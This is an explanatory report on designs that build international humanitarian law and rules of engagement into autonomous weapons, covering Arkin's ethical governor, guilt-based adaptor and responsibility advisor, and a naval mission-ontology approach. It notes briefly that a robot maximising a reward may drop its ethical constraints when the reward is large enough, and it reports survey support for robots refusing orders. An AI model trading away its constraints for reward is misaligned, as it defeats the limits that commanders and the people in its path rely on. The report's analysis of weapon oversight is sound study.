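# Building formal rules of conduct into autonomous weapons without fixing an ethical theory

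## Autonomous weapons, conduct rules and the parts of a rule-following system

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once a person activates it, uses sensors and software to select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already require their soldiers to follow rules of conduct, some from international law and some from their own commanders. Since the 2000s, engineers have worked on encoding such rules in software that a weapon can use to check a proposed attack and stop it if it breaks a rule. Some of these designs leave open which moral theory the rules come from, so that people who disagree about ethics can use the same software.

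### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are a wider category than the nickname "killer robot" suggests. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that some use no artificial intelligence, and that a remotely operated drone may fall outside the category because a person still makes the targeting decisions. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), gives the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander turns it on, fires at any moving object within a set area. The commander can also turn it off, but the entry still counts it as a LAWS because it selects and engages targets itself. The entry also includes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which people can supervise but which react far faster than people do.

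This broad definition is contested. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the competing definitions into a "standard" view and a "demanding" one. The US Department of Defense holds the standard view, in nearly the words used above. That view covers weapons that have existed for decades, such as missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines. The demanding view is much narrower, and fewer bodies endorse it openly, but Lundgren and Wood find it implicit in many arguments against autonomous weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the wording for this purpose.

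A group of governmental experts, meeting under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a text in September 2026. It covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills people, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations machine transcript of the session, the group's chair explained that the text covers a system based on what it can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He added that the text still covers a weapon if people choose only a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is too broad, since it could include an interceptor built only to hit missiles, whose debris can kill people on the ground. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac had already dropped the word "lethal" in *Autonomous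 Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that harm short of death matters too.

Boulanin and colleagues note that the people who configure and launch an autonomous weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the attack. This matters more for conduct rules than the exact boundary of the category, because these people commit to force in advance, based on assumptions about what the situation will be. A soldier who sees that the situation has changed can hold fire, but an autonomous weapon does so only if its designers or operators have provided for the change. Building conduct rules into the weapon is one way to do this.

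### The law and the orders

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It comes from custom and from treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and it binds both sides no matter who started the war. States agreed in 2019 that it applies in full to autonomous weapons. Its duties fall on states and people, not on weapons, so saying that software "complies with IHL" is shorthand for saying that it helps its users to comply.

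Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority stating when, where and how its forces may use force. They normally stay within IHL and are often narrower, and they cannot make lawful what IHL forbids. The law might allow troops to attack an enemy column wherever they find it, while the ROE allow them to fire only in self-defence, or only on one side of a river, because the government fears a wider war. ROE also change much faster than the law, sometimes overnight when a ceasefire begins, so a weapon that follows both needs separate layers for rules that change slowly and rules that change quickly.

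Three duties under IHL come up in nearly every design.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to carrying ordinary passengers. The bus looks the same throughout, but an attack on it after the soldiers have left is an attack on a civilian object. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by their nature, such as tanks and warships, which pose much less of this problem.

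*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Suppose an army lorry full of spare parts stops beside a crowded market. The lorry is a lawful target, but killing dozens of shoppers to destroy it would almost certainly be excessive. The same strike an hour later on an empty road might be proportionate. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and IHL does not specify how much harm a given advantage justifies.

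*Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and the timing, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. For example, if a railway bridge carries commuters by day and ammunition by night, an attacker should wait until night if possible.

The wording of these duties does not settle whether a machine may do the evaluating. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings. Under the first, IHL regulates effects, and armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. Under the second, IHL also requires human beings to make certain judgements, so even a machine that always reached the correct verdict would not satisfy it. They find no general answer in existing law. A better rule-following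 system helps a great deal under the first reading but may not help at all under the second.

### Ethical models and why designers want to leave them open

An ethical model is the moral theory someone uses to derive rules or judge acts. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, divides these theories into the usual three families.

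- Duty-based (deontological) models judge an act by whether it accords with certain duties or rules. If one of those duties is never to attack a working hospital, no number of lives saved elsewhere changes the verdict.
- Outcome-based (consequentialist) models call an act good if it maximises well-being or utility. A machine built on one has to estimate and compare the results of each option, including the option of doing nothing.
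- Virtue-based models ask what a person of good character (brave, merciful, sound in judgement) would do in the situation. They give a programmer few explicit rules, and more often examples of good conduct to work from.

IHL draws on more than one of these. Distinction works like a duty, since deliberately attacking civilians is prohibited whatever the military gain, while proportionality requires weighing outcomes. A designer encoding the law therefore already needs software that can represent both an absolute ban and a comparison of quantities.

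There is also a practical reason to want one architecture for every model, which is that the users disagree. By Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' final text narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL alone and lost its reference to ethical considerations. That does not prove that governments hold rival moral theories, but it does suggest that no shared ethical standard is available for engineers to build to. (States have since given themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without settling whether it will bind anyone, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).)

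The law also differs between allies. Türkiye, a member of NATO, told the same meeting that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and would apply the text only to the extent of its own obligations. Austria's delegate warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Designers of neutral architectures more or less assume that these national differences will persist. Even within one country, the army and the navy may work under different ROE. Keeping the rules in a separate file (the rule set) lets users replace that file and keep the rest of the system, whereas rules inside the program code require new code and new tests for each difference and each change.

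The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues gives a further, smaller reason. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified 49 papers on ethical machines by the theory each one implemented, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four of them. They then sent their classifications to the systems' builders, and 12 of the 18 who answered proposed changes or extra citations, though mostly minor ones. So even after a machine is built, it can be hard to tell which theory it implements, and this adds a difficulty for any design that depends on getting that label right.

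### Six functions, and one rule passing through them

Many machines are restrained by their design rather than by written rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between "implicitly" ethical machines, such as an aircraft autopilot designed for safety, and "explicitly" ethical machines, which have normative premises in their programming or reasoning. A weapon that loads a rule set is explicitly ethical in this sense. Whatever its design, such a weapon has to take in the rules, store them, turn sensor data into facts, apply the rules to the facts, block or allow the action, and record the reason.

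The protection of hospitals is a good test rule because it looks simple but has an exception. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits attacks on civilian hospitals. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after the attacker has given a warning (with a reasonable time limit where appropriate) that goes unheeded.

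**Taking in the rules.** Someone, presumably a lawyer working with a programmer, has to translate that paragraph into a form without loose ends. For any building $x$ it might read:

$$\text{Hospital}(x) \land \neg\,\text{Lost}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Forbidden}(\text{attack } x)$$

$$\text{Lost}(x) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{HarmfulUse}(x) \land \text{Warned}(x) \land \text{Unheeded}(x)$$

This means that if $x$ is a hospital and has not lost its protection, attacking it is forbidden. It has lost its protection exactly when all three conditions hold. The translation already involves choices. The word "Warned" covers the "reasonable time limit" without stating it, and somebody will have to decide how many hours that means.

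The system stores the rule with its source, its version, the dates and area in which it applies, and its rank relative to other rules. The rank matters because a commander may add a rule of engagement that forbids any strike within 300 metres of a medical site, with no exception for misuse. The commander's rule and the Geneva rule then cover the same building. The stricter order should prevail while it is in force, and the Geneva rule must still be in the system when the commander withdraws that order.

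**Turning sensor data into facts.** The rule tests whether $x$ is a hospital, but a camera supplies only pixels. A red cross on the roof, a match with a list of protected sites or a row of ambulances can each support the conclusion that $x$ is a hospital, usually with some probability, and someone must decide how high that probability has to be. Onboard sensors cannot detect other facts, such as whether anyone has warned the hospital, so the weapon must get them from a message log or an operator.

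**Applying the rules to the facts.** Suppose the weapon picks up radio signals typical of a command post and proposes to strike the building they come from. The list of protected sites shows a hospital at that address. Whether the enemy is misusing it is unknown, and the log contains no warning. The rule engine, the component that applies the rule set to the facts, can still reach a verdict. The hospital loses protection only if all three conditions are true, and the warning condition is false, so the attack is forbidden whether or not the enemy is misusing the hospital. If all three were true, the engine would lift only this prohibition, and the strike would still have to pass the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

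**Blocking or allowing.** The verdict must now control the weapon, so no path to the trigger may bypass it. When facts are missing, blocking is the safe default for this strike, but it is less obviously safe for an interceptor protecting the same hospital from a rocket. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out more generally that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. A rule set made up only of prohibitions cannot express this, so it also needs obligations, which are rules that require an action.

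**Recording the reason.** Finally, the system logs the proposed action, the facts it relied on, the rule that decided the matter, the version of that rule, and the time. If the weapon destroyed a hospital because the list of protected sites was out of date, investigators could see from the log that the engine had applied a correct rule to a false fact, and they would look to whoever maintained the list. Boulanin and colleagues treat the ability to trace a weapon's effects back to the responsible people as a condition of respecting IHL. Human witnesses can leave gaps in the record. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The experts' text gives designers little incentive to build such a log. The ICRC had urged states to keep the draft's requirement that these weapons be traceable and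 explainable, but according to Human Rights Watch the final version removed both terms.

### Where the designs part ways

Engineers have taken four main positions on where the checking should happen and how general it should be. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an ethical governor, a separate component that tests each lethal action against stored rules just before the weapon carries it out. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School describe the whole mission and its limits in a formal vocabulary, called an ontology, so that software can check the plan before launch. Other designers build the legal tests into the targeting process, so that nothing becomes a target without passing them. The most general proposals are rule engines that accept rules derived from any ethical theory and leave the choice of theory to whoever loads the rules. Opponents argue that none of this can work,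 because applying the law of war takes human judgement that no rule set can replace.

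## A separate check before every lethal action: the ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the ethical governor with money from the US Army Research Office. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than the Defense Department had given him for earlier work. He called it "a hard sell" and was surprised that nobody ridiculed him when he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting. He planned to survey opinion in the first year, design the system in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

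The governor sits between a robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. It lets each proposed lethal action through, blocks it, or substitutes an acceptable alternative. Arkin took the name from the device that James Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep it within safe limits.

### Why keep the check apart from the controller

A controller has many jobs besides obeying the law, such as navigating and keeping to the mission, so it would be very hard to prove that it never proposes an unlawful attack. A governor makes that proof less important, because it can block an unlawful proposal if every path to the weapon runs through it. The governor can also be much smaller than the controller. Keeping the rules as data lets a lawyer read them and a commander add one for a single mission.

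Arkin also makes a moral argument based on how soldiers behave. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's Office on American soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Despite their ethics training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do. Arkin argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It does not get angry or take revenge. It also need not fit new information to existing beliefs, as people under stress do, an error he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

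These figures are good evidence that soldiers often fall short, but not that a machine would do better. Arkin does not expect machines to be perfect. He is convinced that they can outperform soldiers, though he concedes that it is too early to tell whether his own project will succeed. Some of his reasons, such as better sensors and faster combination of information, have little to do with the governor. They depend on machines becoming much better at telling combatants from civilians. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes this as beyond the state of the art in most situations. The paper assumes that someone will solve this problem, and that the governor's job is to act properly on the answer.

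*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a final report to the Army, describes a survey in which 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. However, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life at all, in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a lot of computer experience, so these results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

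### What a stored rule looks like

Arkin's team calls each rule a constraint and stores it as a record with seven fields. Their published example is a prohibition that protects cultural property.

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies to this mission | Active |
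| Brief description | A short label for people | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The text of the law or order | Cultural property may not be attacked, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | A class used for ordering, such as discrimination or proportionality | Left out of the example |
| Logical form | The formula that the software evaluates | Target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark |

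The software evaluates only the logical form. The descriptions allow the system to show an operator why it blocked an attack. The format doesn't guarantee that the description and the formula agree, and here they differ slightly, because the description covers the building while the formula also covers the area around it.

The rules are stored in two databases. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions from IHL, which persist across all missions. Changing them requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the ROE for the current mission, which can include prohibitions and obligations. A commander's stricter order, such as the 300-metre limit around medical sites, becomes another prohibition in short-term memory. Since any single prohibition is enough to block an attack, the order prevails without anyone ranking it against the hospital rule in long-term memory.

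When the type field marks a record as an obligation, the obligation is always to use lethal force and always comes from the ROE. IHL therefore appears in the system only as prohibitions. But IHL also includes positive duties, such as warning civilians where circumstances permit, and a record that can only require or forbid an attack has no obvious place for them.

### From evidence to verdict

The governor has two halves. In the first, evidential reasoning, an evidence generator takes in the proposed action, the robot's sensor data, information about the target, mission details such as the permitted area, and any outside intelligence. It turns these into assertions, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a medical facility, and posts them on an "evidence blackboard", a shared store that the second half reads. The generator recomputes the evidence every time the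 controller proposes an action, so an old verdict does not carry over to a new situation.

The second half, constraint application, fetches the active rules from both memories. A constraint interpreter (this design's rule engine) fits the assertions into each rule's formula and works out whether the formula is true. The last component, the lethality permitter, is the gateway to the robot's hardware. If it receives a suppression message from the interpreter, it turns the proposed action into a non-lethal one, which in the prototype means that the robot continues its mission.

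The algorithm runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. It then goes through these steps.

1. If the system has not identified the target with enough certainty, there is no attack.
2. The interpreter evaluates every active prohibition. If even one is true, it suppresses the attack, reports this and asks for a new plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the system instead notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
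3. If every prohibition is false, the interpreter evaluates the active obligations. If none is true, it suppresses the attack.
4. If at least one obligation is true, the system looks for a proportionate way to carry out the attack. It attacks if it finds one and otherwise holds fire.

The middle two steps are the core of the design. For a proposed lethal action $a$:

$$\text{Pass}(a) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \big(\forall c \in C_{\text{Forbidden}}:\ c \text{ is false}\big) \;\land\; \big(\exists c \in C_{\text{Obligate}}:\ c \text{ is true}\big)$$

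In words, an action passes only if every active prohibition is false and at least one active obligation is true. (An earlier version of the algorithm went straight from optimising proportionality to attacking. The later one adds an explicit branch for the case where no proportionate attack exists.)

The governor therefore never lets through force that is permitted but not required. Suppose the ROE contain one obligation, to engage enemy convoys, and the robot finds a single enemy tank in the permitted area. IHL allows an attack on the tank and no prohibition applies, but no obligation does either, so the governor blocks the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan write in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that "permissibility alone is inadequate." They designed the governor this way because they want each use of force to trace back to an order that a person wrote for the mission.

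The governor blocks any attack that is permitted but not required. This is stricter than the law, but it also removes a chance to hold back. Soldiers who have permission to fire can still choose not to, out of mercy or because something seems wrong. To get the governor to pass the same attack, a commander has to rewrite the permission as a requirement. If the attack then violates no prohibition and passes the proportionality test, it goes ahead whenever the controller proposes it, unless a person steps in.

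Missing information also affects the two kinds of rule in opposite ways. If the system lacks a fact that an obligation needs, the obligation is not true and the attack stops. But if a cemetery is missing from the map, nothing puts "near a cultural landmark" on the blackboard, so the prohibition does not become true and does not stop the attack. Since the governor only examines proposed actions, it also cannot correct a controller that fails to propose an action when it should.

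Arkin and colleagues think first-order predicate logic (statements about objects, their properties and their relations) is enough for the governor, because IHL and ROE state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They do not think they need deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, although their diagram of the governor uses that term. The prototype used even simpler logic, with true-or-false statements joined by AND and OR, in an interpreter written in the programming language Lisp.

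They claim that "other more sophisticated reasoning engines can be substituted" for this one "without loss of generality". This seems right about the interface, since any engine that accepts assertions and rules and returns a verdict could be used. But a better engine might not help much by itself. Someone would have to write richer rules for it, and Arkin has become more cautious about how easy that is. In his chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he lists widely acknowledged difficulties with machine ethics: rules tend to be abstract, their terms are open to interpretation, and they often conflict in specific cases.

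### How the prototype weighs civilian harm

An attack that passes both tests still has to be proportionate. Arkin's team takes its standard from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who calls it the principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect excuses foreseen civilian deaths if the attacker does not intend them and they are proportionate. Walzer adds that the attacker must also actively try to reduce them. The design therefore combines duty-based prohibitions with an outcome-based proportionality step. (The team says so openly, although the design contains moral assumptions that are harder to see.)

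The prototype represents proportionality as a table. Each target has one of five levels of military necessity, and expected collateral damage falls into one of four categories: none, low, medium or high. For each level of necessity, the table sets the highest category of damage that the governor allows.

| Military necessity of the target | Worst collateral damage accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
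| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The team describes all these values as purely hypothetical, so we can't conclude much from the details, but the table's structure still matters. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limits. Level 5 has no upper limit, so only the prohibitions still protect civilians. The test also depends on a number for necessity and an estimate of damage that both come from outside it.

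The collateral damage estimator searches for a way to attack that stays within the table's limits. It starts with the most effective weapon available and rejects every way of using it that would break a prohibition. It then picks the remaining option with the least expected harm. If that harm is too great for the target's level of necessity, it tries again with a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets the limits, the governor blocks the attack.

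This search is weaker than Walzer's principle. It stops at the first weapon that meets the limit and minimises harm only among the uses of that weapon, so it can miss a less powerful one that would have harmed nobody. A designer could fix this fairly easily by comparing all the options before choosing, though this would take more computing time and might reduce the chance of a successful attack.

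### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own software for specifying and simulating robot missions. In both scenarios below, a simulated unmanned aircraft flies a set route and may engage enemy forces only inside designated zones. The team gave it a controller that proposes to attack every enemy it identifies, so all the restraint had to come from the governor. In a deployed system, the team would expect the controller to have its own ethical limits, with the governor as a second check.

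In the first scenario, enemy fighters have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones. Arkin and colleagues based this loosely on a real event reported in 2006, in which the American military declined to bomb Taliban at a funeral. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator records that the target is identified, is inside the zone and is close to a cultural landmark, since the prototype counts a cemetery as one. The cultural-property prohibition therefore applies, and the governor blocks the attack before checking obligations or proportionality. It also passes on the reason, so the human commander can learn which rule stopped the attack.

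In the second scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true, so the case reaches the proportionality search. The search rejects options that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers it, and options that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that much harm. It selects an option that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

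The taxi makes this the more informative of the two examples. The governor found no attack that would harm nobody besides the target, but it still allowed one because the expected harm was within a limit that its designers had written into a table. For a target at the lowest level of necessity, it would have had to block the attack unless it found an option that harmed nobody else.

Both scenarios are demonstrations. Arkin's team reports no success rate, no comparison with human operators and no trials with wrong or missing facts. The same people wrote the rules, the map and the test cases, and the governor received a correct description of each scene. The scenarios therefore show that the parts work together and that the logic produces the intended result when the facts are right. They provide almost no evidence of how often a governor would prevent unlawful attacks in a real war, where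 the team itself says that establishing the facts is the unsolved part.

### Before the mission: the responsibility advisor

The algorithm requires someone to have assumed responsibility, which a person does through a component called the responsibility advisor. Arkin and colleagues designed this component partly to answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. They reply that people can explicitly accept responsibility, one rule at a time, before the robot is deployed.

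The operator first enters their name, military identity number and date of last training, which the system verifies. They then choose a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor displays each obligation to use force in plain language, along with relevant past cases, and the operator must acknowledge the obligations one by one. It then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor. Arkin and colleagues add that whoever wrote the rules of engagement and whoever translated them into machine-readable form are also responsible.

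The advisor also manages overrides. One operator can stop an attack at once and without explanation, but forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two authorised people. They first see each rule they would be breaking, and a report then goes to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues do not generally recommend this second kind of override, and they suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

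To test the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user and tried to set up two missions. One was the cemetery case. The other came from video footage in which a helicopter crew shot three fighters and then, on instruction, killed the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times, which showed that the screens worked. Further experiments were still running to test whether operators who see the screens comply with the law more often. It seems quite possible that people would click through them, as they do with most software agreements, and type their names without understanding much of what they were accepting.

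### After a mistake: the ethical adaptor

The ethical adaptor handles attacks that pass every test but still do more harm than the system predicted. It keeps a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they say it is only a number and the robot feels nothing.

After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground, and compares this with the forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, guilt rises by

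$$\text{Guilt}_j = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i)$$

where $\beta_j$ is a weighted sum of the harms in situation $j$, $\theta_i$ is a threshold for robot $i$, and $a_j$ is a scaling factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. Criticism from operators can also raise the total. As it rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum it disables all of them, and the robot can do only non-lethal work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened. During a mission guilt never falls, unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

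In the team's example, the robot predicts no civilian harm, but its attack kills two noncombatants and badly damages a civilian building. With a medium-importance mission ($a_j = 0.75$) and the threshold left out, the sum is

$$0.75 \times [(2 \times 1) + (1 \times 50) + (1 \times 25)] = 57.75$$

out of a maximum of 100. The 2 stands for the two deaths. The 50 and the 25 are for underestimating the casualties and the damage to the building, by one step each. This first attack costs the robot its most destructive class of weapon. A second one, which again kills more noncombatants than predicted, takes guilt to the maximum and ends all lethal action.

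The deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the bad forecast. If the robot had predicted the two deaths and the target's importance had allowed them, they would have added almost no guilt. A single friendly casualty raises guilt to the maximum. The team chose all the weights arbitrarily and presents them as placeholders, and different weights would make the robot behave very differently. Whatever the weights, unexpected harm can only make the robot less destructive for the rest of the mission, which is useful but doesn't protect the people whose deaths trigger the change. The design also included a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions to the rule set, but the team had not implemented it.

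### After the grant

Arkin delivered his final report in September 2009 and said the project had met all its goals, but he did not know what the Army would do with the result. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Communications of the ACM, though he thought the Defense Department's continued contact with him might be a sign of interest. According to Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of his 2009 book on the architecture, he readily admits that it is impossible to tell whether ethical military robots will ever exist. Eight years after the report, in his UNODA chapter, he still described ethical autonomy as very early basic research and put its use in battle "a decade or two away".

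Arkin's group also adapted the governor for health care, in a small humanoid robot that helps people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The robot's rules come from occupational therapy manuals, and it intervenes when the relationship between patient and caregiver starts to go beyond acceptable bounds. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the whole point of the architecture was to be general. The adaptation supports the claim that the rules can be swapped while the general approach stays the same, at least when the new rules also come from a written manual.

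It is weaker support for the idea that the governor could take its rules from any ethical theory, because in both cases the designers began with a code that a profession had already agreed on. Arkin later studied cases where there is no such agreement. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, on how a robot can reconcile the different outcomes that alternative ethical frameworks produce.

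## Checking the mission before launch: the Naval Postgraduate School's mission ontology

Arkin's governor checks each attack when the robot proposes it. A group around Don Brutzman at the US Naval Postgraduate School wants to finish most of the checking before the robot leaves the ship. People write the mission and its limits, software checks them for gaps and contradictions, and a commander approves the result. The robot then follows the mission without ever reasoning about ethics. The group works mainly on underwater and surface vehicles, which can be out of radio contact for long periods.

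### Why keep ethics out of the machine

A navy captain who sends a boat crew over the horizon can't supervise them, so the captain gives them orders with limits and remains responsible for what they do. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) want the same arrangement for robots, because only human beings can take moral responsibility. Holding a commander responsible is fair only if they could reasonably foresee what the robot would do. That is difficult if the robot works out its own conduct from general principles, however good the principles are. A robot that follows a short plan with a fixed set of branches is much easier to predict, since the commander can read the whole plan before approving it.

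This is probably the best argument for the approach, because it holds even if machines are good at ethics. The commander of a robot with excellent moral judgement would still have to answer for decisions that nobody could predict.

Brutzman and colleagues also argue that their constraints are firmer than the alternatives. A robot that maximises a numerical reward may give up ethical behaviour if the mission's reward is large enough, especially if it has learned the rewards from data. A robot that looks for similar past cases may fail to find the relevant one. In their design, the robot stops what it is doing when it is about to break a constraint, however much the mission would gain if it continued.

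The constraints can be simple. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues list no-fly zones, time limits and actions that need permission, and argue that these let people supervise a robot without constant communication. None of this requires new artificial intelligence. Robert McGhee, a senior member of the group, wrote in 2016 that ethical constraints on robot missions "are possible today", and that introducing them immediately is a moral imperative.

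### Three levels and three exits

The group's Rational Behavior Model divides a robot's control software into three levels, which correspond to the crew of a naval vessel.

- The execution level does the work of junior crew members, who carry out direct commands such as "Left rudder 30 degrees".
- The tactical level does the work of watch officers. It combines many such commands into a task, for example searching an area.
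- The strategic level does the work of the commanding officer and decides which task comes next.

Most ethical constraints belong at the strategic level, which starts a task and waits for the tactical level to report how the task ended. The strategic level responds in the same way whether the report comes from a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard. A tester can therefore type in different outcomes and see how the mission proceeds.

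The group writes the strategic level as a finite state machine, which is a flow chart with a fixed number of boxes, and calls it a Mission Execution Automaton. Each box is a goal, and the way a goal ends determines what follows:

$$\delta:\ \text{Goals} \times \{\text{succeed},\ \text{fail},\ \text{constraint}\} \;\to\; \text{Goals} \cup \{\text{complete},\ \text{abort}\}$$

The current goal and which of the three exits the robot takes determine the next goal or how the mission ends. The robot takes the "succeed" exit when it has achieved the goal. It takes "fail" only when failure is final, so if an engine doesn't start at the first attempt, the robot stays in the same goal and keeps trying. It takes "constraint" when it detects that continuing would break one of its constraints.

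The constraint exit is separate from the failure exit because the two often call for different responses. The group's standard example is an underwater robot that searches Area A, takes a sample there, searches Area B, and then meets another vehicle in Area C. It must also stay at least 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. If the search of Area A fails, the robot moves on to Area B. If it is about to break the constraint in Area A, it skips Area B and goes straight to Area C. With a single exit for both cases, the planner could not send the robot to different places, and no one could tell from the mission log which had happened.

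The group has not always made this distinction so clearly. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) calls the third exit "exception" and typically links it to a phase where the robot holds and waits for instructions. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), a flow chart for a rescue mission, sends the robot to "Halt and await further orders" after an unexpected problem. If unforeseen trouble and an approaching breach share an exit, the planner again can't give them different responses. Halting is also a safer default for a boat than for an aircraft that is low on fuel.

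### From a mission file to a proof

A planner writes the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a text format with labelled fields and a fixed vocabulary of goal types. A search goal might specify a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres and require an 80% probability of detecting what is there. The vocabulary is still a little awkward, since planners had to use "SampleEnvironment" as the goal type for scanning an area for ships, according to the group's 2020 report.

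Ordinary software can check that an AVCL file has the right fields in the right places, but not that the mission makes sense. A converter therefore rewrites the file as three-part statements, such as "Rescue mission, starts with, Search". The terms come from the Mission Execution Ontology, the group's formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. The ontology also contains rules, for example that a mission must start with exactly one goal and that a constraint on a whole mission applies to every goal in it. A general-purpose reasoning program then combines the rules with the statements and looks for contradictions.

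Two relations connect the mission to a particular vehicle. *canExecute* means that the vehicle can complete a given goal, and *canIdentify* means that it can recognise when it is about to break a given constraint. For a vehicle $v$ and a mission $m$:

$$\text{CanPerform}(v,m) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall g \in m:\ \text{canExecute}(v,g)\big) \;\land\; \big(\forall c \in m:\ \text{canIdentify}(v,c)\big)$$

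So a vehicle can perform a mission only if it can complete every goal $g$ and recognise every constraint $c$. If the vehicle has equipment that can test a constraint, the reasoner can infer that the vehicle can identify it, so the planner doesn't have to enter each *canIdentify* by hand.

Brutzman and colleagues say that the ontology supports three kinds of proof: that the vehicles can complete the goals, that at least some ways of carrying out the mission might achieve them, and that the vehicles will not violate a constraint however the mission is carried out. The last claim is by far the strongest, and it depends heavily on the inputs. *canIdentify* is either true or false and has no error rate. If a sonar detects nine ships out of ten and someone records it as able to detect ships, the proof succeeds, but the robot may still hit the tenth ship. It would be more accurate to say that the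 plan contains a response to every breach that the vehicle recognises in time. How often the vehicle recognises a breach in time has to be established through the simulation, testing and certification that Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) also consider necessary in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*.

### A small search-and-rescue mission

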